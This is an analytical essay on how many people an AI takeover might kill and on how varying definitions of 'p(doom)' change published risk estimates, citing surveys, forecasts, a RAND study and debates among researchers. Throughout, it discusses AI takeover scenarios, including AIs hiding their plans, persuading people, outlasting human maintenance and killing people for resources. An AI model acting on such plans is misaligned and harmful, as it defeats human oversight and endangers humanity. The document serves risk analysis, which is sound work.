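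Even someone who accepts that humanity could survive through trade might doubt the terms. Another commenter pointed out that the highest bidder might want a frozen copy of humanity, or a zoo, and would put the chance of straightforward survival through trade well below 50%. Greenblatt finds it surprising that the highest bidder would want something people consider as bad as death. But after further thought, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

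A different objection is that an AI that cares slightly about people might spend none of its resources on them. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 will buy only peaches if both sell for the same price, rather than spend 1% of the budget on apples. In the same way, an AI might prefer a universe with people in it, other things being equal, but still prefer an extra galaxy to saving them, since even a billionth of the reachable universe is an enormous amount of matter.

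Greenblatt replies that he means a kind of caring that does lead an agent to make small sacrifices. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. This answers the charge that his argument contains a mistake, but it makes the 85% harder to accept, because the AI must care in a particular way about beings who already exist. A general preference for worlds with humans in them would not be enough.

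An AI that cares slightly about people might also fail to spare them for reasons that have little to do with how much it cares. An impatient AI might be very reluctant to accept a month's delay, and a disorganised one might never get round to a task that mattered so little to it. The most serious problem is competition. Suppose two AIs each control half of the world's industry, which doubles every month, and one of them stops expanding for a month to build shelters for people. Its rival will then have twice as many factories, and the AI that stopped will see its share fall from a half to a third, even though sparing people would take almost nothing from the two AIs combined.

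### An AI that doesn't care at all

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues against the usual hope that an AI completely indifferent to people would leave the Earth alone because there is far more energy elsewhere. He says the AI could take both. Living things contain energy, and the AI would take it as long as collecting it used less energy than it yielded. If the AI instead enclosed the sun to capture its light, the Earth would freeze.

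He adds that a species that has just built one superintelligence could build another. People might be no threat to the first AI, but a rival of equal ability would be, and he thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever. One commenter doubted this, because an AI with the resources of a solar system could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using a tiny fraction of those resources.

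Soares also doesn't expect people to survive by being useful. The number of horses fell sharply after cars arrived, and the remaining horses survive largely because some people like them. A capable enough AI could rearrange the matter in a human body into a better worker or trading partner. Survival would therefore depend on the AI liking people, and Soares thinks that making it care about people even a tiny amount is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

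The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that he thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of involving billions of deaths, not 99%. He estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of total resources by killing people. With so little to gain, he argued, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is only about $100, and people spend far more than that to protect wildlife, respect the dead or treat strangers decently.

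Christiano did not mean this to be very reassuring, since in his account a takeover might kill billions of people even though the AIs would rather have spared them. He expected people to die mainly because AIs were fighting one another and could not risk delay, because weak AIs could not win without killing, or because an AI had some other preference incompatible with human life. He thought each of these was a more likely cause of death than complete indifference.

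Soares conceded that his argument covered only an utterly indifferent AI, and that he could not confidently rule out humanity ending up in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about "something kinda like humans". But he expected it to replace people with a version it liked better, which he counted as killing them. He did not expect long wars over resources, because he thought one AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

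Soares's later work with Yudkowsky explains why they doubt that an AI's slight concern for humans would protect them. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such an AI to people who want to preserve nature but would get rid of the parasites if they could. The AI's other preferences might lead it to edit humanity in the same way. It might also grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them, since they are the most numerous animals. On this view, very few of the ways an AI could care about people would leave them free and flourishing.

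The book's argument gives good reasons to expect a bad future, but it doesn't show that everyone would die. Several of its examples leave people alive, for instance in a small world that indulges their cruelty as well as their kindness, or permanently under the values of the 2020s. Soares and Yudkowsky's separate reason for expecting extinction is that they doubt an AI would pick up even a slight wish to keep people around.

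There is little evidence about whether an AI would care about humans. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we can study, and most of them care at least a little about weaker creatures. That makes it hard to believe that the odds of such concern are one in a trillion, but humans may have it because they evolved in groups whose members needed one another. AIs learn from human writing, and developers reward them for acting kindly, which might produce real concern or only a habit that disappears when nobody can punish them. Christiano could see lowering the chance that an AI cares a little to 50%, but not to 10%. That range seems more reasonable than near-certainty in either direction. According to the table above, it implies that expansion would kill a large share of people in more than half of takeovers, about twice Greenblatt's figure.

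Some of the dispute is only about what counts as death. An AI could scan people's brains, let their bodies die and run the copies on a computer. Greenblatt thinks this might take as little as a trillionth of the AI's resources, and he does not count it as death if the person agreed to it or would accept it after reflection. Many people would count it as death, and one commenter thought that a large part of the public would find being copied and traded to aliens more frightening than dying. Under Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky, the world has ended if no biological humans are alive on the Earth's surface, even if contented copies of them exist.

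### Whether the middle is empty

An average of 50% could mean that half of humanity dies, or that a coin toss decides between everyone and no one. One critic of Greenblatt's estimate expects something close to the coin toss and gives these chances for superintelligence:

| Outcome | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone dies, or the AI keeps a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people die | 8% |
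| Fewer than 1% die | 63% |

These chances cover all futures, including those in the last row where people stay in control. The critic separately says that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. We can recover that number if we count the first two rows as takeovers, which make up 37% of all futures, and assume that takeovers in the middle row kill half of humanity. The average is (29 + 4) / 37, or 89%.

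The calculation leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points in the last row, the average would fall to 33 / 47, or 70%. So the gap between 89% and Greenblatt's 50% comes partly from disagreement about how often an AI could seize power without killing many people.

The critic's main argument is that people would fight an AI that was boiling the oceans, and either they would stop it early or it would decide to remove the threat for good. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals can hold down deaths in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, after which deaths may rise steeply, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. An AI whose power was growing fast would also soon have the means to kill humanity many times over, so it would be a coincidence if it had just enough to kill half. The critic compares this to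 plane crashes, which tend to kill either everybody on board or hardly anyone.

The argument about sudden failure is plausible for a very powerful AI. The comparison with planes is weaker, because everyone on a plane goes through the same crash, whereas people are spread over every continent. Plagues and wars have usually killed a fraction of the people exposed to them. A struggle between several AIs, or a pandemic released by an AI that then lost, could well kill 20% or 60% of humanity. Such intermediate death tolls could be ruled out only if one AI became so strong, so quickly, that weaker ones never had the chance to attempt a takeover.

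Greenblatt's headline figures don't determine how likely intermediate death tolls are. Each row of the next table has a 25% chance of extinction and an average death toll of about 50%, but the chance that most people die varies widely between rows.

| The other 75% of takeovers | Chance that more than half of humanity dies | Chance that most people die but not everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of them kill a third of humanity | 25% | 0% |
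| A third kill 99%, the rest almost nobody | 50% | 25% |
| Half kill two thirds, the rest almost nobody | 62.5% | 37.5% |

Greenblatt gave a more detailed distribution in an earlier comment under Soares's essay. He first estimated a 50% chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people and about a 33% chance that it kills everyone. He later revised this to a 40% chance that it kills more than half of humanity and a 20% chance that it kills more than 99%, which implies a 20% chance that it kills between 50% and 99%.

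For the critic, we treated 37% of futures as takeovers, and the middle row makes up 22% of those. If its death tolls are spread evenly between 1% and 99%, about half of them are above 50%, so roughly one takeover in nine kills most people but fewer than 99%. Moving the threshold from near-extinction to "most of humanity" would therefore change the verdict in somewhere between 10% and 20% of takeovers, which is enough to matter but may be fewer than defenders of the lower threshold expect.

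Whether a takeover kills everyone or nearly everyone could matter just as much. By Greenblatt's original figures, about 17% of takeovers would kill more than 99% of people but leave some alive. The critic does not distinguish extinction from an outcome with a few survivors kept in a zoo.

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

In the RAND study, Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, examined whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could do it. Their hypothesis, which a single counterexample would disprove, was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that they expected people to be "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for that.

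| Threat | RAND's verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Extinction cannot be ruled out, but the team could not say whether it was likely |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

The RAND team found a possible counterexample to its own hypothesis, though the danger in it does not obviously come from AI. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's report as calling it "a potential falsification". The main obstacle to extinction by pathogens is that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach them too. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if AI sped it up, because people could move to cooler places.

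Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the aim of killing everyone;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

If any one of these were missing, the attempt would fail. Today's AI depends on power stations and data centres that people run, and the RAND team expected those to shut down once enough people had died. An AI that killed most of humanity too early might therefore destroy itself before it could kill the survivors. It would not face this risk if robots could do the maintenance, and even some critics who disagree about the rest of the study think such robots may be closer than RAND assumed.

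The Sociable quotes the report's team as warning that a much smaller population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe", so extinction could follow even if enough people survived at first. This fits Rodriguez's view that very small groups of survivors are in danger. Whether a catastrophe counts as near-extinction or extinction therefore depends partly on how long afterward one counts the survivors.

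RAND and Soares consider different situations, so RAND's finding that extinction could not happen by accident need not contradict Soares's expectation that people would die as a side effect. RAND's AI starts in a world that people run, where it has to gain access and hide its plans. Soares's AI has already taken over. It controls industry, doesn't need human workers and has nobody left to deceive, so it already has everything on RAND's list except the aim of killing everyone. It may not need that aim, because covering the planet in machinery would make it uninhabitable whether or not the AI wanted anyone dead.

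### No hurry after a loss of control

Critics who study extinction risk made a similar complaint about the RAND report, arguing that people who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI could likewise gain control by killing a few people, or by persuading and paying the rest. After that it would face no time pressure and might not need advanced weapons.

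The Dutch example is stronger than the death toll of the bombing suggests, because in the years after the surrender, the occupiers and their collaborators deported and murdered roughly three quarters of the country's Jews. A population that has lost the power to resist can face far worse than the attack that defeated it. RAND estimated what an AI could do to humanity while it was still free, so its estimate is a poor guide to what an AI could do after a takeover.

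Defenders of the study replied that the critics had changed the question, because RAND had deliberately considered only ways of killing everyone and had not claimed that a takeover or a nuclear war would be tolerable. They also complained that the critics had not named any method the team overlooked, and argued that even a very intelligent AI would have a limited set of tools. The first point is fair, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* separately describes loss of control as increasingly plausible. The second point is weaker after a takeover, because an AI that controlled the food supply would not need a new method.

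An AI with unlimited time could kill everyone, but that doesn't mean it would. Once safely in control, it would have one less reason to, because it would no longer need to kill people to win. Its choice would then depend on whether it wanted their land, energy or atoms, and whether it cared about them enough to leave them some.

The answer can depend heavily on the period considered. Two people could agree about everything an AI would do this century and still disagree about whether the takeover would end in extinction. Suppose people under AI control faced a 0.1% chance of extinction every year. The chance would be about 1% over ten years, 26% over Greenblatt's 300 years, and more than 99.9% over 10,000. This model suits a world where AIs keep fighting or their aims keep drifting, but not one where an AI with fixed aims decides at the start to keep people alive, because the risk would be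 concentrated in the first few years.

| Question in dispute | What it depends on | Evidence that would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would AIs give up a billionth of their resources to spare people? | Motives | Whether concern for people learned in training lasts as AIs become more capable |
| Could some people survive an AI that tried to kill them all? | Human resilience | How well isolated groups could hold out, and how long AIs will need human workers |
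| Would people who survived a takeover stay alive? | Time | Whether an AI's aims remain stable, and whether rival AIs can keep the peace |

### Whether the death toll should change what people do

Greenblatt thinks these differences should rarely affect anyone's decisions. Humanity would lose control of its future whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people on average, and whether its chance of causing extinction was 10% or 90%. Christiano also considers the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable, whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

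Cheap precautions can be worth their cost whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people. Lowering the chance of a takeover by one in a million would save an average of 2,050 lives at the lower death toll and 7,380 at the higher. At $10 million a life, that is worth about $21 billion or $74 billion. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion safety programme would pass a cost-benefit test in either case, if the test counted lives worldwide.

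For someone who counts only people now alive, the death toll from a takeover can determine whether measures with larger downsides are worthwhile. Suppose a long pause in AI development would remove a 5% chance of takeover but delay medical advances that would have saved 164 million people, or 2% of humanity. If a takeover killed 25% of people, the pause would prevent about 103 million deaths on average, fewer than the delay would cause. If a takeover killed 90%, the pause would prevent 369 million. Someone who also cares about humanity's control over its future could favour the pause in both cases, which is probably why the difference in death toll matters so little to Greenblatt.

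The death toll also matters for honesty in public warnings. One commenter on Soares's essay argued that most people care much more about whether their families will die than about who will own the galaxies, so a speaker who worries mainly about the galaxies could win their support on false grounds by telling them that death is nearly certain. Soares denied that he had misled anyone and said he would call every plausible future he could see after such a takeover death.

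Some precautions make sense only if intermediate death tolls are possible. Greenblatt notes that measures that cannot prevent an eventual takeover might still reduce deaths from earlier failed attempts. For example, better defences against pandemics could save hundreds of millions of people from a weak AI that released a disease but failed to take over. They would help much less against an AI strong enough to try again.

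## How the choice of definition changes estimates of doom

Greenblatt's and Christiano's estimates of how many people would die assume that a takeover happens. People often give a p(doom) without stating a condition, date or outcome. Someone with settled views on everything AI might do could therefore honestly give several different figures, depending on which of these they assumed.

### One set of beliefs, several figures

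Suppose someone divides what AI might do by 2100 into five outcomes that don't overlap. They give a 5% chance to extinction, 3% to a disaster that kills most people but leaves the survivors in control, 12% to a permanent AI takeover that leaves most people alive, 10% to a limited catastrophe, and 70% to none of these.

| What "doom" means | Outcomes included | p(doom) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone dies | 5% | 5% |
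| Most people or everyone dies | 5% + 3% | 8% |
| Humanity permanently loses its future | 5% + 12%, plus up to 3% | 17–20% |
| Any catastrophe | 5% + 3% + 12% + 10% | 30% |

Where the figure falls in the third row's range depends on how likely survivors of the disaster that kills most people would be to rebuild. If they had an even chance, the figure would be 18.5%.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, define doom to include extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices. They exclude a loss of political control that leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Under this definition, p(doom) in the example would be 8% to 11% if a quarter of the takeovers destroyed that freedom.

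A broader definition can give a figure above 30%. One forum survey, *How likely do you think it is that the overall value of the future will be drastically less than it could have been*, avoided the term "existential risk" because people sometimes confuse it with extinction risk. But its wording also covers futures in which nothing terrible happens and people waste their opportunities. If the person in the example assigned 30 of the 70 percentage points without a catastrophe to such futures, their answer would be 47% to 50%.

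An estimate also depends on the conditions it assumes. Suppose all the outcomes in the third row require superintelligence, and the person thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds it by 2100. If someone does, the chance of extinction is 10%, and the chance of a lost future is 34% to 40%.

### What the surveys of AI researchers asked

The best-known figures come from surveys described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). In the 2023 survey, different groups of AI researchers answered different versions of the question. In the table, "the outcome" means "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

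| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI advances cause the outcome? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Will they cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Will human inability to control advanced AI cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| If AI can outperform humans at every task, will its long-run impact be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

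None of these questions is about extinction alone, so a researcher who answered 5% might have been thinking almost entirely of extinction or almost entirely of disempowerment. The person in the example could answer 17% if they considered a comfortable life under AI control "similarly severe", or 5% if they didn't.

The answers also differ in ways that definitions can't explain. The median probability that losing control of AI would cause the outcome was twice the median for AI advances in general, even though the first is one case of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

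For the last question, respondents divided 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. This question produced the lowest mean, even though respondents were told to assume that very capable AI would exist, which should have raised their estimates. The mean may have been lower because they also had to assign probabilities to good outcomes.

Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked the question. Estimates were much lower when people saw the odds of other rare events. Small differences between surveys therefore deserve little weight, whichever definition of doom they use.

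AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace replied in July 2025 that results from a 2024 round of the survey "should be out soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers as a benchmark. Kauk put the first question in the table to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the models are probably repeating published estimates. If so, their answers also contain whatever mixture of extinction and disempowerment those estimates did.

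Smaller surveys have used similar wording with more worried groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% from the audience at a Harvard event. These people had chosen to attend, and the organisers had changed the wording and asked them to pick a range instead of giving any number they liked.

In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers working on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". One put extinction alone below 10%. Another said an outcome wouldn't count as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. People can interpret a question differently even when it names the outcomes.

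### Forecasts with separate thresholds

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the risks of catastrophe and extinction separately, which avoided part of this problem. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Under this definition of extinction, unlike the strict one, humanity would count as extinct even if a few thousand people survived in bunkers. The table shows median forecasts for AI from AI experts and from "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-term questions, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar.

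| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts: catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts: extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters: catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters: extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' forecast of catastrophe by 2100 is four times their forecast of extinction, and the superforecasters' is nearly six times theirs. Changing the date makes a much larger difference. The experts' forecast of extinction by 2100 is 150 times their forecast for 2030, and the superforecasters' is 3,800 times theirs. Two people who agree on what doom means can therefore still seem to disagree greatly if one is thinking about this decade and the other about this century.

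In a follow-up survey, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Under the same AGI assumption, they put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 3%.

A 2023 project brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's final median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. But when the question covered a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low wellbeing, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

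The broader definition was paired with a longer period, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The period was probably important, because the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, while the sceptics expected this around 2450.

The project also used an unusually narrow definition of existential catastrophe. Apart from extinction, it included only events that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Permanent AI rule over several million people and a booming economy would not qualify. One reader who expected takeovers of roughly this kind thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes AI might cause.

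The organisers separately asked whether more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, both well above their figures for existential catastrophe. Here, defining doom as most people dying would have given a higher p(doom) than defining it as a lost future, the reverse of the worked example. Which definition gives the higher estimate depends on how likely the forecaster thinks peaceful takeovers are, and on whether they count as a lost future.

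### What "catastrophe" meant in the newest panels

Two large panels have since published forecasts whose headline figures look incompatible. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. In May and June 2026, another panel estimated the chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die because of AI. The median expert put it at 0.08% by 2030 if AI progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

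Most of the difference comes from the thresholds. Saeri and colleagues classed harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something less measurable, such as democracy. A single very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* shows that the top category in their scale also included an "existential threat to humanity", so a costly cyberattack and human extinction could receive the same score. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

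The 2026 panel also forecast a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or caused $100 billion of damage.

| Panel and outcome | Period | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saeri and colleagues: catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21.5% |
| 2026 panel: at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| 2026 panel: more than 10% of humanity dies, slow AI progress | By 2100 | 2% |
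| 2026 panel: more than 10% of humanity dies, rapid AI progress | By 2100 | 10% |

Experts on the 2026 panel also gave a 25% chance that the smaller disaster would happen by 2031 if it happened at all. Multiplying that by 62% gives about 16%, which is not far from the 21.5% in the first row. The panels' estimates look much closer when the thresholds are similar.

The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) kept the earlier study's alternatives when it described the risk to the public as a chance of mass death, huge financial losses "or" a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A reader who remembered only the million deaths would overestimate what the experts had predicted.

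The 2026 panel has newer figures than the tournament for the 10% threshold, but they aren't a simple update. The tournament's experts gave 12% by 2100 without assuming any particular rate of progress, and the two groups had different members. The new results include no forecast of extinction, so the latest one from a comparable exercise dates from 2022.

### What public figures meant

Some of the estimates that public figures gave in 2026 clearly refer to extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three, from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic; Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI; and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes older estimates from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the AI researcher Yoshua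 Bengio, which were worded much more loosely.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Period or condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None stated |
| Williams | 70%, reportedly | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None stated |
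| Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None stated |

The person in the worked example would give a figure of 5% using Hubinger's definition, but could give 20% using Amodei's wording, or more if some limited catastrophes were bad enough to count. So Amodei's range doesn't show whether he thinks extinction is more or less likely than Hubinger does.

Published lists of estimates often hide these differences. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction, then includes Amodei's 10–25% in a table of examples. The article also quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but restates it as "by 2030". If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030.

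Axios was more careful with Amodei's estimate, describing it as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome". Axios warned readers that the meaning of "doom" varies, but right afterward it placed his figure beside other people's without saying which outcome each person had in mind.

Researchers also mistake broader estimates of doom for estimates of extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes Wikipedia's list of p(doom) figures as estimates of extinction, although its footnote quotes Wikipedia's broader definition, "existentially catastrophic outcomes". Grey and Segerie warn that definitions of doom vary, yet they call the 14.4% mean from the researcher survey an "extinction risk".

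Their list also gives Christiano's figure as 46%. In a 2023 post, that was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20%. A reader who took 46% as his estimate of extinction would be using a number more than twice his estimate for most people dying, a broader outcome that includes extinction.

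Writers can prevent this confusion with a brief definition. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives one in a parenthesis near the start of the blog post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, saying that "x-risk" will mean only extinction by AI.

### Whether to drop the term, split it or keep it

Some people would rather abandon the term p(doom) altogether. The forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)* says the term could mean AI killing everyone within ten years, within two centuries, or soon after someone builds superintelligence. People who argue about the number may actually disagree about whether current methods can produce AGI, or about how hard it is to align. The post also says the term is unpersuasive, because critics dismiss the figures as invented and a high p(doom) has come to signal membership in a subculture. It recommends naming specific events when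 talking to people who understand probability, and just telling everyone else that AI is risky.

The complaint about ambiguity is correct, but plain language can be even more ambiguous. "Risky" could mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance, and it doesn't name an outcome either. One commenter on the post recalled that many people had dismissed arguments about tiny probabilities and enormous futures as a kind of blackmail, and began to listen when they heard that the probability wasn't tiny. Making that point requires at least a rough number. Another commenter objected that a p(doom) stated without conditions encourages fatalism, because it makes the probability seem fixed regardless of policy. Adding a condition like Williams's, that there is no regulation or slowdown, largely resolves this objection.

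Shendruk rejects the numbers, calling each one "a hunch with a percent sign". Nobody has data on past extinctions caused by AI, and averaging many guesses doesn't create any. The large effects of wording on estimates support this criticism. But any decision about how much to spend on safety implies some view of how likely the danger is. Rough figures are useful for telling 0.1% from 10%, but much less so for telling 5% from 8%. For a person whose beliefs resemble those in the worked example, specifying which outcome the estimate covers may therefore matter more than refining the number.

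Others would keep the estimates but split them up. Commenters on the post suggested giving separate probabilities for the arrival of AGI and for doom if it arrives, or forecasting measurable changes such as a given fall in population, economic output or democracy. These forecasts can miss a peaceful takeover in which both population and output rise. Another suggestion is to estimate separately whether humans die out and whether the future contains much value. That would distinguish extinction caused by non-conscious machines from extinction followed by a flourishing civilisation of conscious ones.

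A single probability of doom is shorter than a breakdown by outcome, and sometimes it loses little information. Lists usually give Yudkowsky's P(doom) as above 95%, so a broader definition could raise it by at most five percentage points. A single total may also be enough for someone who considers extinction and permanent disempowerment equally unacceptable and only wants to know whether to build a system. Cappelen and colleagues keep the term P(doom) but state which outcomes it covers and give a time frame of a few thousand years. They note that "the stricter the notion of doom, the lower its probability", and invite readers to substitute their own terms.

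A combined probability of mass loss of life or disempowerment is less helpful to people who don't think the two are equally bad. In an Effective Altruism Forum poll from December 2025, about 80% of respondents didn't count disempowerment as doom. The few who gave probabilities had a median of 15% for mass loss of life and another 15% for disempowerment without it. The reported median p(doom) was therefore 15%, but including disempowerment would have roughly doubled it.

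The poll is weak evidence of how people in general use the word. Its 21 respondents were forum readers who chose to take part, and even in a random sample of that size, a result of about 80% would be compatible with a true share of roughly 60% to 92%. Its author also arranged the scenarios from worst to mildest, an order that not everyone would accept. Still, the poll shows that a speaker can't assume listeners will take the word to include disempowerment, even if they are familiar with the idea of existential risk.

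Surveys could reduce the confusion by specifying a date and an assumption about policy, then asking people to divide 100% among outcomes that don't overlap. In conversation, two figures would often be enough. The person in the worked example could say that by 2100 there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and a 12% chance that it takes permanent control while most people live. Saying this instead of "my p(doom) is 17%" lets a listener who disagrees know which part to dispute.
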